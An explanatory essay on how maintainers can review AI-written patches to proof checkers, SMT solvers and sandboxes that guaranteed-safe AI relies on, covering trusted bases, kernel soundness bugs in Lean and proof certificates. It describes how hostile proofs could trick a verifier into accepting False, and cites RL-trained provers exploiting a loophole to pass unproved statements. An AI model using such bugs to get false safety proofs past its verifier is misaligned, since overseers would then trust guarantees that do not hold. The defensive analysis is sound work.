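# Accepting AI-written patches into proof checkers, SMT solvers and sandboxes

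## What a verifier is and why guaranteed-safe AI depends on its code

A verifier is a program that people rely on to check something instead of checking it themselves. The two main kinds are proof checkers, which accept or reject mathematical proofs, and SMT solvers, which determine whether any values make a logical formula true. Engineers use both to show that software and chips meet a specification, and mathematicians use proof checkers on theorems. Some AI safety researchers want to rely on verifiers much more heavily. Under their proposals, called guaranteed-safe AI, a powerful AI system (or the code it writes) would act only after a verifier had accepted a proof of safety. An error in the verifier could void that guarantee.

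Verifiers are also ordinary software. Users report errors, somebody writes a patch, and a maintainer, who has the right to merge patches into the project, decides whether to accept it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit, run and submit code with little human input, can now write such patches. How carefully a maintainer should review a patch depends on what the patched code does.

### The parts of a verifier, and what one contradiction does

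A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program for writing proofs that a computer checks. Most of its code helps the user, through search procedures, notation, and metaprograms (code that runs inside the proof assistant and builds definitions or proofs). *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a verification project in Lean, explains that none of this code needs to be trusted, because a core called the proof kernel checks the steps of each proof against the axioms and rules of the logic. If faulty automation builds an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

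Users still have to trust the kernel and everything it depends on, such as the compiler that built it and the processor it runs on. The trusted computing base, or trusted base for short, is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". Janota (2026), who has built an SMT solver, describes tools like Z3 and cvc5 as the workhorses of software verification, hardware design and security analysis. Engineers typically use these solvers to look for counterexamples. To show that a program never divides by zero, an engineer writes a formula describing an input that makes it do so, and gives that formula to the solver. The answer "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists. The engineer can usually expose a wrong "satisfiable" by trying the input the solver returns, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" comes with no input to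 try.

A soundness bug is an error that lets a verifier accept something false. (The opposite error, rejecting a valid proof, wastes time but misleads nobody.) In standard logic, a single false statement is enough to prove any other statement. Suppose a checker accepts both P and not-P. From P it follows that "P or Q" holds for any Q. Not-P rules out P, which leaves Q. Q can be a famous theorem or the claim that some controller is safe. Logicians write the contradiction as False, so "a proof of False" is the standard demonstration that a checker is broken.

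*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that Trail of Bits, a security company, found while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. Lean had two ways to compute a slice of a text string, and they disagreed on a one-byte slice at an extremely distant position. Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original string. This made it possible to prove in Lean that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows immediately. The bug was not in the kernel. The proof needed an option that adds the result of compiled code as an extra axiom, which puts the compiler into the trusted base, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms shows the addition. Lean's developers closed the issue five days after the report.

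The sandbox belongs on the same list, although it proves nothing. It confines untrusted code so that the code cannot affect the rest of the machine. Proof checking needs one because a stranger's proof may include metaprograms, which run when the file is processed normally. The release notes for version 4.32.1 from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug that a malicious metaprogram could use to make the kernel accept False. They add that such a program, running in the same process as the kernel, already had more direct ways to do this.

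### What the guaranteed-safe framework asks of its verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines several earlier proposals into one framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier has to supply a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The argument for requiring such a guarantee is that testing can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release.

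One of their examples is translating a program from C to Rust, with a language model writing the translation. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of security flaw. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. The verifier would check a proof that the translation meets the specification under those conditions.

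Dalrymple and colleagues use "verifier" broadly. Their scale starts at level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee. Ad hoc tests are level 1, fuzzing (the automated search for inputs that cause failures) is levels 4 and 5, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9. Level 9 includes formal proof, where the bound is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires that a human can read and check the proof. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above, and add in a footnote that level 9 is enough for formal proofs. On this view, humans need not understand the system or the proof because they can understand the verifier, which takes just a few hundred lines of human-written code.

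The guaranteed-safe AI framework can account for errors in the world model. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90%. The framework has no comparable adjustment for a soundness bug in the verifier. A faulty verifier can accept a proof about a system that fails at the first step, and the stated bound will be the same as if the proof were valid.

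*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the dependence precise. Safe(P) is the statement that program P never violates its specification. It has the form "for every n, a certain mechanical check succeeds", which logicians call Π₁. To conclude from a proof of Safe(P) in a theory T that Safe(P) is true, we also need T to be consistent, meaning that T does not prove False. Consistency is enough for Π₁ statements because if Safe(P) were false, some run would violate the specification, T could confirm the violation by calculation, and T would then prove both Safe(P) and its negation. A safety proof therefore still depends on an unproved assumption about T. In practice it also depends on the kernel, the code that implements T, because a kernel with a bug can accept False even when T is consistent.

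### The rule that AI may not write the checker

The division of labor behind guaranteed-safe AI goes back to *Provably safe systems* (2023). Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a scheme that would hold up even if the AI were an adversary much smarter than its users. They argue that finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidate strings of symbols grows exponentially with length, but that checking a proof takes little computation. Their example is Metamath, a very simple proof language whose verifier, 300 lines of Python, runs in linear time and can check any proof in ZFC, the standard set theory of mathematics. Anyone, trusted or not, can therefore do the search, while people stay responsible for the specification (with AI assistance) and the checker: "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

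Tegmark (2025) repeated the claim in *Provably Safe AI*, calling the approach "vericoding". A human writes the formal specification, and an AI writes the program and the proof. Models at the time succeeded on 82% of such tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The checker in the talk was again 300 lines of Python.

This argument seems right about who may write proofs, because a correct checker gives the same verdict whoever wrote the file. But it also assumes that the people responsible for the checker wrote it, understand all of it, and make any changes themselves. This is a reasonable assumption for 300 lines that implement a fixed and very simple language.

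The assumption is much bigger for the systems people use for large proofs. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0 list 159 changes, several of them in the kernel. One replaced a cache whose answers depended on the order of earlier queries. Another made the kernel check more of the rules it generates for itself, and a third capped the size of the numbers it will compute. Lean also began to require a newer version of GMP, an outside arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in corner cases. People had to write and judge each of these changes, so for a program like Lean, a rule about who writes the checker is mostly about who maintains it.

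The wording also leaves open whether an agent may draft a kernel patch if a maintainer studies every line before merging it. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for code that humans both wrote and understand. On a strict reading, an AI has written part of the checker, so the patch could meet only the second condition. If understanding is what matters, the question becomes whether the maintainer actually understands the patch and how others could verify that.

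### Three roles for AI

AI systems now write proofs, search verifiers for bugs, and write verifier code. Tegmark and Omohundro built their scheme around AI-written proofs, which had become routine by 2026.

The bug hunting picked up in the summer of 2026. With help from GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found the kernel bug that Lean 4.32.1 fixed on July 22. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. The disproof exploited a different kernel bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026). On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after the report. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then ran an AI specialized in cybersecurity on the kernel and found more programming mistakes, all of which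 the developers fixed.

Agents have also written whole verifiers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent build an SMT solver with no human-written code. The solver handles one of the simpler classes of formula, equations between functions with no fixed meaning, and outputs a formal proof when it returns "unsatisfiable". Lean's public listing of proof checkers, the Kernel Arena, includes a kernel written entirely by an agent. That kernel accepts all 54,475 declarations in a core part of Lean's library and declines anything outside the fragment it supports. Goertzel (2026) reports in *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* that OpenAI's Codex completed a Metamath verifier that Mario Carneiro had begun in Lean, and calls the result "plausibly correct".

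These are mostly new programs, and a user who distrusts them can ignore them. But a patch to a verifier that people already rely on reaches every user at the next release. Agents do work on such projects. In the copy of Z3's history that Libre-Chip (2026) hosts, GitHub's Copilot agent appears as co-author of commits from June 2026, though these changed automation files, not the solver.

A bad patch can do more harm when AI agents write proofs and hunt for bugs. If agents produce proofs faster than people can read them, the kernel may be the only thing that checks every step. Anyone with a strong model can also now find an error that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July fix, suggested that this was why a bug in Lean's kernel and one in a separately written checker were found within about a week of each other. The same search helps maintainers if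 they or their allies run it first.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest proof a kernel has checked so far is probably the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced on September 4, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents turned a version of his argument into a complete computer-checked proof between August 7 and 17. The proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the community library it builds on. Humans occasionally set priorities, and the only Lean they wrote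 was the one-line statement of the goal.

Nobody has read this proof the way referees read Wiles's, and the project's documentation says it "has not been refereed as mathematics". Anthropic removed the agents' comments before release. During the run, the agents reviewed one another's statements and caught several false ones, but at least one false lemma passed a first review before another agent computed a counterexample.

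Confidence in the result comes from the checks run afterwards. Anthropic's team recompiled every theorem from source, then built the whole tree as a single project, a build that fails unless the final theorem rests on exactly Lean's three standard axioms. The tool comparator confirmed that the theorem matches a reference statement and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separately written kernel in Rust, also accepted every declaration. Anthropic expects more work of this kind and suggests that formal proof may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with what AI produces.

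Lean 4.34.0 came out ten days after the announcement. It fixed three bugs that allowed a proof of False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime system beneath it. Selsam had reported all three using OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda had also accepted one of the three bogus proofs. The bugs don't count against the Fermat proof, since each needs a deliberately constructed input, and Lean's developers say that they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. In guaranteed-safe AI, though, proofs normally come from an untrusted source. Tegmark and Omohundro want their proofs to hold against a superintelligent adversary, which would look for such inputs.

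## Listing the code that has to be trusted

A maintainer can start reviewing a patch by checking which files it changes. A mistake in a proof assistant's kernel can put every theorem in doubt, but one in the help pages misleads nobody about a theorem. Most files fall somewhere in between, depending on what users want guaranteed and whether they trust whoever wrote the proofs.

The idea of a trusted base comes from computer security. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, traces it to Rushby, who argued in 1981 that a system is secure if a certain subset of its components behaves as expected. For verified software, the survey uses Kumar's division of the trusted base into formal models of components such as the processor, unmodeled components such as the linker or the operating system, and the tools that check the proofs.

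A mathematician mostly wants to know that a theorem has a valid proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, explains that this requires trusting the logic, whichever kernel checked the proof, the compiler that built that kernel, and the machine it ran on. A company that ships a verified program also needs the running program to behave as proved, so it must also trust the Lean compiler that translates Lean into C, the C compiler, and every hand-written replacement for a Lean function. A compiler patch can therefore matter much more to the company than to the mathematician.

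The author of the proof matters too. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls a proof attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if the code is full of mistakes. It calls an attempt malicious if the code is written to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. With malicious attempts, even bugs that an honest author would almost never hit matter.

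### What a bad patch to each layer could do

The table below is for a proof assistant built like Lean. The last column assumes that users run the checks Lean's developers recommend: listing the axioms behind a theorem, replaying the stored proofs through the kernel, and giving untrusted proofs to comparator, which builds them in a sandbox and compares their statements with a trusted copy.

| Layer | What a faulty patch could cause | Would a later check catch it? |
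|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The kernel accepts a proof of False. | Usually. A separately written kernel rejects the proof, unless it has the same bug or the proof also exploits a different bug in it. |
| Parser and printer | Users read a different statement from the one the kernel checked. | Rechecking the proof doesn't help, because the proof is valid. Comparing the statement with a trusted copy catches many cases. |
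| Elaborator (which fills in what the user left out) and metaprograms | An invalid proof, a mistranslated statement, or harmful actions during the build. | The kernel rejects invalid proofs, and a replay catches theorems that bypassed it. A mistranslated statement passes both. |
| Language runtime (memory, files, basic data types) | Memory corruption in any program built on it, possibly including the kernel. | For proofs, yes, if a checker with a different runtime repeats the work. Compiled programs have no such backup. |
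| Compiler | Compiled code gives wrong answers. | The axiom list shows which theorems depend on compiled code. Other kernels cannot redo those calculations. |
| Libraries | A definition has an unexpected meaning, or a fast version of a function disagrees with its definition. | The kernel checks the library's proofs, but a wrong definition passes. |
| Operating system and hardware | Any program gives wrong or falsified results. | Perhaps, if somebody repeats the check on a different system. |
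| Build scripts and test files | The build attacks the machine or produces something other than the reviewed source, or a deleted test lets a later mistake through. | A sandboxed rebuild limits the damage from the build. Only a reviewer is likely to notice a missing test. |
| Human-written specification | The proof is valid but establishes the wrong thing. | No. A person has to read the statement and its definitions. |

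A soundness-critical change is a patch to code whose failure could make a verifier accept something false. Kernel patches are the obvious example, but kernel errors are also the most likely to be caught, since other programs can repeat the kernel's work. Later checks are much less likely to catch a misprinted theorem or a wrong specification.

### Kernel patches and issue #14484

The kernel bug that Hulin found in July 2026 (issue #14484 in Lean's tracker) came from a missing check. While checking a function's body, a kernel replaces the function's argument with a temporary placeholder called a free variable. No finished declaration should contain one, because nothing outside the function determines what it stands for. Lean's kernel checked this for definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" declarations, whose contents the logic keeps hidden. According to the Lean Language Reference's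 *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the patch applies the same check to all three.

Only a hostile metaprogram running inside the kernel's process could have used the gap, and it would have had easier attacks available. Users of comparator were safe because comparator exports the finished proof to a file and checks it outside the sandbox, where no metaprogram can reach it. But the bug behind the false Collatz disproof worked even through comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

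Issue #14484 was still worth fixing. A kernel that relies on other code to pass it well-formed declarations has a larger trusted base than one that checks them itself, and somebody may later call that kernel from a program with weaker protections.

Lean's developers now publish this kind of sorting. The notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes under kernel soundness and robustness:

- Two fixed soundness bugs that affected comparator users, unless they also ran an external checker such as nanoda.
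- Three fixed soundness bugs that did not affect comparator users, including #14484.
- One fixed a possible soundness issue, also without effect on comparator users.
- The other six made the kernel stricter or had no known effect on soundness.

A patch's subject is a poor guide to its group. Two of the twelve changed how the kernel handles universe levels, the labels that rank Lean's types to prevent paradoxes. One closed a hole that comparator users were exposed to, while the notes describe the other as "not a soundness bug".

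### A bug underneath a proved program

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, April 2026) describes testing lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip in Lean and proved it correct without human help. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

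Gopinathan gave the code to a Claude agent and asked it to look for vulnerabilities. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up if it knew the code was verified. He also removed an optional link to the original C library so that the agent would test only the Lean version. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, testing tasks such as decompressing files and unpacking archives. It also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 test files by hand, modeled on past zlib vulnerabilities.

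After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it had found two other bugs. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no proof covered. The reader crashed on files that declared a very large size because it tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the actual file.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, in the C++ function that reserves memory for arrays of bytes and numbers. This function adds the size of a small header to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to a tiny number. The runtime then reserves only a few bytes, and the program can write far past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the bug, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan published.

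This is good evidence for verification, since fuzzers normally find memory errors in compression code written in C. It also shows two limits of proofs. The theorem above covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, not a hostile archive from elsewhere, and no theorem about a Lean program covers the C++ code underneath it.

A Lean proof can be checked without Lean's runtime by exporting it to nanoda, a checker written in Rust, so Gopinathan slightly overstates the dependence in writing that every Lean proof assumes a correct runtime. A second checker written in Lean would still rely on that runtime. A compiled program such as lean-zip has no comparable way to avoid it, so for its users a runtime patch deserves about as much care as a kernel patch.

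### When a definition and its compiled code disagree

Many Lean functions have two versions, a logical model that proofs are about and an implementation that compiled programs use. The Lean Language Reference explains that the logical model of strings specifies their behavior in terms of arrays of bytes, while compiled programs store each string's length and use optimized operations. If the two versions of a function differ on even one input, a proof that relies on compiled code can establish a contradiction.

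The string-slicing bug that Trail of Bits found was a disagreement of this type, between the definition and the compiled code. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the bug, and the editor put its usual blue check marks next to the absurd proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A contributor proposed a patch for the memory-safety problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the maintainers merged it within about three hours. The disagreement remained until another contributor fixed it with a second patch days later. Someone who saw the report only as a memory bug might have closed it after the first patch.

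Similar bugs have turned up in other layers. In October 2025, *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) showed that Lean's compiler had turned a very large 64-bit constant into 1, which was enough to prove False. A developer posted a fix within five hours. Two months later, *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025) reported a bug in the standard library. Compiled code used a faster version of a function that combines the elements of an array, and the two versions handled an out-of-range endpoint differently. Neither bug was in the kernel. The library bug is easier to miss in review because a patch that speeds up an array function doesn't look like a change to the trusted base.

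All of these contradictions need native evaluation, the option that turns compiled results into axioms. A user could refuse such proofs, as comparator does, but some serious work depends on them. The final theorem in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) depends on 1,215 of these axioms, because compiled code does the large exact calculations. The project discloses this and supplies two standalone Python programs that replay the calculations from the same data. This is a sensible precaution, since other Lean kernels have no access to the compiler and can't check those steps.

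### Does the system show the statement it proved?

A parser reads the text that a user types, and the elaborator fills in what the user left out, such as the types of variables, to produce a complete formal statement and proof. The kernel checks this output, not the user's text. To display a theorem, a printer turns the formal statement back into readable text.

The kernel's check protects against errors in this part of the system only if somebody confirms that the kernel accepted the proof in question. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's front end before version 4.20.0 that let unproved statements pass as proved. The bug involved a command that searches for applicable lemmas, and at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. The paper predicts that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole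 that raises their reward, which can happen without anyone intending an attack.

A subtler failure is a valid proof of a statement that the user has misread. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) asked how a person could use a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence for the theorem. As *QED at Large* summarizes the answer, the person must establish both that the proof follows the rules of the formal system and that the theorem means what they take it to mean. A computer can check whether the proof follows the rules, but not whether the person has understood the theorem.

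Freek Wiedijk's 2012 paper *Pollack-inconsistency* made part of the second problem testable. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. If it reads a printed formula as a different formula, or gives an error, the printout was not a reliable record of what the system proved. Wiedijk showed that the proof assistants of the time all failed to some extent, and outlined how changes to printing and parsing could fix them.

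Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* that the Isabelle2025-2 release still sometimes left out type information that a reader would need when it printed formulas. For example, if c and d could each have many types, and a formula contained the pair (c, d) with both set to the same type, Isabelle printed only "(c, d)". When it read this back, it inferred the most general types, which allow c and d to have different types. The printed formula was therefore more general than the original.

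The bug came from an optimization that removed type labels classified as redundant. Kappelmann and colleagues fixed it and added tests, but noted that without an exact specification of the printer, it was hard to justify the fix or rule out similar bugs. Their specification requires that filling in the most general types in the printed text gives back the original formula. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote Isabelle proofs that a simplified version of the algorithm meets this specification. The simplified version leaves out several small optimizations in the real code, which is a significant gap because the bug was in an optimization.

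Printing formulas and reading them back in is an easy regression test for printer patches. Kubota describes a system called R0 that prints entire proofs, reads the output back in, and stops if a proof fails or the second printout differs. But Mark Adams, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Zero, replied that passing this test is not enough, because a system could print "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true". Every formula would then pass, but the user would still be misled.

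*Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that even without a printer bug, an attacker could change a definition deep in a theorem's dependencies, where referees are unlikely to look, or use lookalike characters to hide the change. A better kernel wouldn't catch this, because the declarations are logically valid. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) presents a proof checker that is itself proved correct, but the checker has the same limitation, because its users still have to trust the Isabelle front end that turned their text into the formulas being checked.

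Comparing statements by machine avoids much of this, provided that someone wrote the reference statement correctly in a trusted environment. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* gives the example of a definition of integer multiplication that doesn't describe multiplication. The kernel would accept theorems about it, but they would be about some other operation. So a patch that changes only a definition or a notation in a specification may need as much attention as a patch to the kernel.

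### Tools that add a translation on top of Z3

Dafny, F* and Verus let programmers write a program together with its specification and check mostly automatically that the program meets it. Dafny and F* are programming languages, and Verus works on Rust programs. All three typically translate this check into logical formulas and send them to Z3, so the trusted base includes both the translation and Z3.

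*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes how Dafny turns a program into formulas to prove. Dafny first translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie. For each piece of code s and desired result Q, it then computes the weakest precondition, wp(s, Q), which is exactly what must hold beforehand for s to finish with Q true. If the programmer has promised that P holds at the start, the formula to prove is P ⟹ wp(s, Q).

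Suppose the code adds 1 to x, the programmer promises that x is at least 10 at the start, and x must end up greater than 10. The weakest precondition is x + 1 > 10. Dafny has the solver search for an x that is at least 10 but for which x + 1 is not greater than 10. No such number exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and Dafny reports the code as correct.

Now suppose that x is a 64-bit number in a Rust program, and that a faulty patch makes the translation treat it as an integer with no upper limit. Z3 receives the same formula and again correctly answers "unsatisfiable". But the program fails if x has the largest 64-bit value, because x + 1 doesn't fit. Improving Z3 wouldn't catch this error, because the error is in the translation.

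*Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) cites earlier work that found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) notes that Dafny translates a program into a language such as C# or Rust, then uses that language's own tools to build it. A user who runs the result has to trust both steps. Both projects are trying to replace parts of this chain with proved code, the first for a subset of Dafny.

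*AlgoVeri* (2026), which compares AI-written verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean, describes a trade-off between how well AI models perform and how much code has to be trusted. The models did best in Dafny, but Dafny depends on Z3, "a massive software system with a known history of bugs", while Lean has a small kernel. This contrast is fair for ordinary Lean proofs, but weaker for proofs that use native evaluation and for any Lean program that somebody compiles and runs.

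A tool with a large trusted base can still usually give correct verdicts. Amazon's cloud division used Dafny to rewrite and verify the engine that authorizes customer requests, and *MINIF2F-DAFNY* reports that the engine runs a billion times per second. But while a bad change to Dafny's translation affects Dafny's users, a bad change to Z3 can affect the users of all three tools, because they all rely on it. Most of those users will never read Z3's list of changes. By default, the tools accept "unsatisfiable" from Z3 without a proof that another program could check.

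## Moving code out of the trusted base with checkable proofs

If Z3 had to supply a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer, and a much smaller program checked that proof before anyone used the result, a faulty patch to Z3's search code could do far less damage. The patch might make Z3 slower or cause it to fail on formulas it used to solve. But a wrong "unsatisfiable" would have no valid proof, so the checker would reject it.

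Such a record is called a proof certificate. Like Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the scheme relies on checking a proof being much easier than finding one. Reviewers can concentrate on the checker and the statement it checks. Proof assistants have worked roughly like this for decades, and SAT solvers (simpler relatives of SMT solvers) for more than ten years. SMT solvers have only partly adopted the approach.

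### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

Lean users often call tactics, which are programs that search for a proof of the current goal. A tactic can use any method, including an outside solver or a language model, but it must produce a proof object that spells out every logical step for the kernel to check. Merging a bad patch to a tactic therefore usually leads to an error message.

The proof object is data, so a second program can check it too. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk made this a test for proof assistants and named it after N. G. de Bruijn, who designed the early proof language AUTOMATH. According to the definition quoted in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022), a system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The proof may run to several megabytes, but the checker can be small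 because the logic has few rules. Someone who doesn't trust a proof's supplier at all can write their own checker, and then needs to trust only that checker and the logic. Rocq and Lean both meet the criterion.

Robin Milner found another way to keep search code out of the trusted base. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs, and in 1972 these easily filled the memory of a computer that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to store only the theorems and discard the proof steps.

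Once the steps are gone, the system needs another way to stop a faulty tactic from returning a theorem it hasn't proved. Milner used an abstract data type, a type whose values a program can create only through a fixed set of operations. In an LCF-style system the type is "theorem", its starting values are the axioms, and its operations are the inference rules. One operation, for example, takes the theorems "P implies Q" and "P" and returns the theorem "Q". If a tactic tries to construct the theorem "Q" without using these operations, the programming language's type checker rejects the code. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle all use this design.

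Either design lets a maintainer accept a patch to a tactic without trusting it, but the designs differ in what users still have to trust. With the LCF design, users trust the programming language to protect the theorem type, and they trust that no other code in the same process bypassed that protection. OCaml, the language of HOL Light, has a function that can bypass it. The LCF design also leaves no certificate to check elsewhere unless the system recorded one, as Isabelle optionally can.

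This is a disadvantage when proofs are hostile. After the false Collatz disproof, some people suggested restricting Lean's metaprograms so that they couldn't express the attack. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's stored proof files directly or modifying the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations by itself, in its own process. He considers this separation one of the main advantages of storing proofs.

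### Pollack's case for a checker people can read

Pollack was answering DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, by reading and discussing it, whereas a machine-checked proof can only be accepted or rejected on faith. Pollack agreed with their account of mathematicians, but thought formal proofs could go through the same social process. Readers can't get through a huge formal proof, but they can read the program that checks it, provided that the program does no searching. They can also write their own checker, or rerun someone else's with a different compiler and processor.

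The argument requires a checker that is much shorter than the proofs, which hasn't always been the case. Pollack repeats J Moore's remark that, until Shankar used the theorem prover NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a doubter would have done better to read all of NQTHM's proofs than its code, because the code was longer. With proofs as long as the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a doubter would now do far better to read the checker.

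Pollack didn't think certificates could remove all need for trust. He didn't believe that two independent computing platforms would wrongly agree on a proof, and worried more about bugs in the checker. Proving the whole platform correct wouldn't remove the need for trust, since that proof would be too long to read and would itself need a checker.

He also saw that there is a trade-off between the size of a certificate and the work of checking it. Omitting routine steps makes a proof smaller, but the checker then needs more time and more code to reconstruct them. If the proof includes every step, the checker can be simple, but the proof may be too large to store. For example, a step may require two expressions to compute to the same value. A checker can always settle this in principle, but the computation may be too long to be practical. If the program that found the proof also found a shortcut,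 it can include the shortcut in the proof, and the checker only has to follow it. Much of the later work on solver certificates has been about how much detail to include.

### Paulson's case against storing proofs

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Milner solved this problem fifty years ago. His *Why don't you use dependent types?* (2025) calls proof objects "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space". He returned to the subject in July 2026, after Lean's kernel and nanoda had both accepted the Collatz disproof. His *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) compares proof objects to a spare car that you tow everywhere on a trailer, and that doesn't work either when your car breaks down.

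Paulson said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Nanoda caught all the further kernel mistakes that Selsam had found with AI that summer. However, these were deliberate attacks, not errors met in ordinary work, and nanoda missed one of the three bugs that Lean 4.34.0 later fixed.

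Paulson also claims that the systems with proof objects are the ones with large kernels. He doesn't fully explain the connection, but a plausible reason is that storing every step of a long calculation makes the proof enormous. Designers can avoid this by having the kernel do the calculation, so that the proof only has to include a reference to it. An LCF-style system needs this less because it discards the steps after performing them.

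Lean's history fits this account. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel during the whole life of Lean 3. Lean 4's developers then extended the kernel, partly for speed, with arithmetic on very large numbers, built-in projections (which extract one field from a record) and nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values, and it is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. The Collatz disproof needed two bugs, one in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types and one in how nanoda handled projections. Both features are among the additions Carneiro lists.

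Isabelle's developers instead built recursive data types and functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. A mistake there would make the construction fail without producing a false theorem. Paulson compares the work to breaking rocks, and isn't sure why systems like Lean can't do the same. A preprocessor described in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) suggests that they can, at least in part. It can construct any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones, along with proofs that the constructed type behaves as it should. Breitner wrote it for people who want to build verified checkers. Lean's developers have also begun revising the logic to make checkers easier to write.

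There is also an argument for larger kernels. Andrej Bauer wrote on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) that twentieth-century logicians worried about what people can prove in principle, while we now have to worry about proving things in practice. He wanted trusted checkers to be more flexible and to carry out basic computations themselves. This would make more work for patch reviewers, because each computation moved into the kernel brings some optimized code with it, and that code then needs the most careful review in the project. The new cap on the size of numbers in Lean's kernel, 128 megabytes by default, is an attempt to limit that work. According to the Lean Language Reference, the cap keeps the kernel's arithmetic within the range where the outside library has had plenty of use.

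Paulson seems right that a certificate is worth much less if the program that checks it keeps growing. Checking time, at least, is now a weaker objection to storing proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new checker goes through the stored proofs of all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Whether to store proofs also depends on who wrote them. In 2022, Paulson wrote that designing a proof assistant to withstand deliberate tampering "smacks of paranoia", which is a fair view if the users are honest mathematicians. Guaranteed-safe AI assumes that the author of the proof may be hostile, which makes it very useful to have a proof file that can be checked on another machine.

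Breitner tried to apply this principle to the checking process itself. Starting on July 30, 2026, he had Claude modify nanoda so that it justified every step in a small LCF-style system for set theory. If the checker decided that two expressions were equal, for example, it also had to prove that they stood for the same set. The modified checker got through a sizable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to carry all the set-theoretic statements and repeat type checks solely to produce the justifications. Breitner abandoned it and turned to proving a checker correct once and for all.

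### SAT certificates: DRAT and LRAT

A SAT solver handles formulas whose variables are either true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. As with SMT solvers, "unsatisfiable" is the answer that needs a certificate, because the solver has to rule out every combination of values, and there may be far too many to check one by one.

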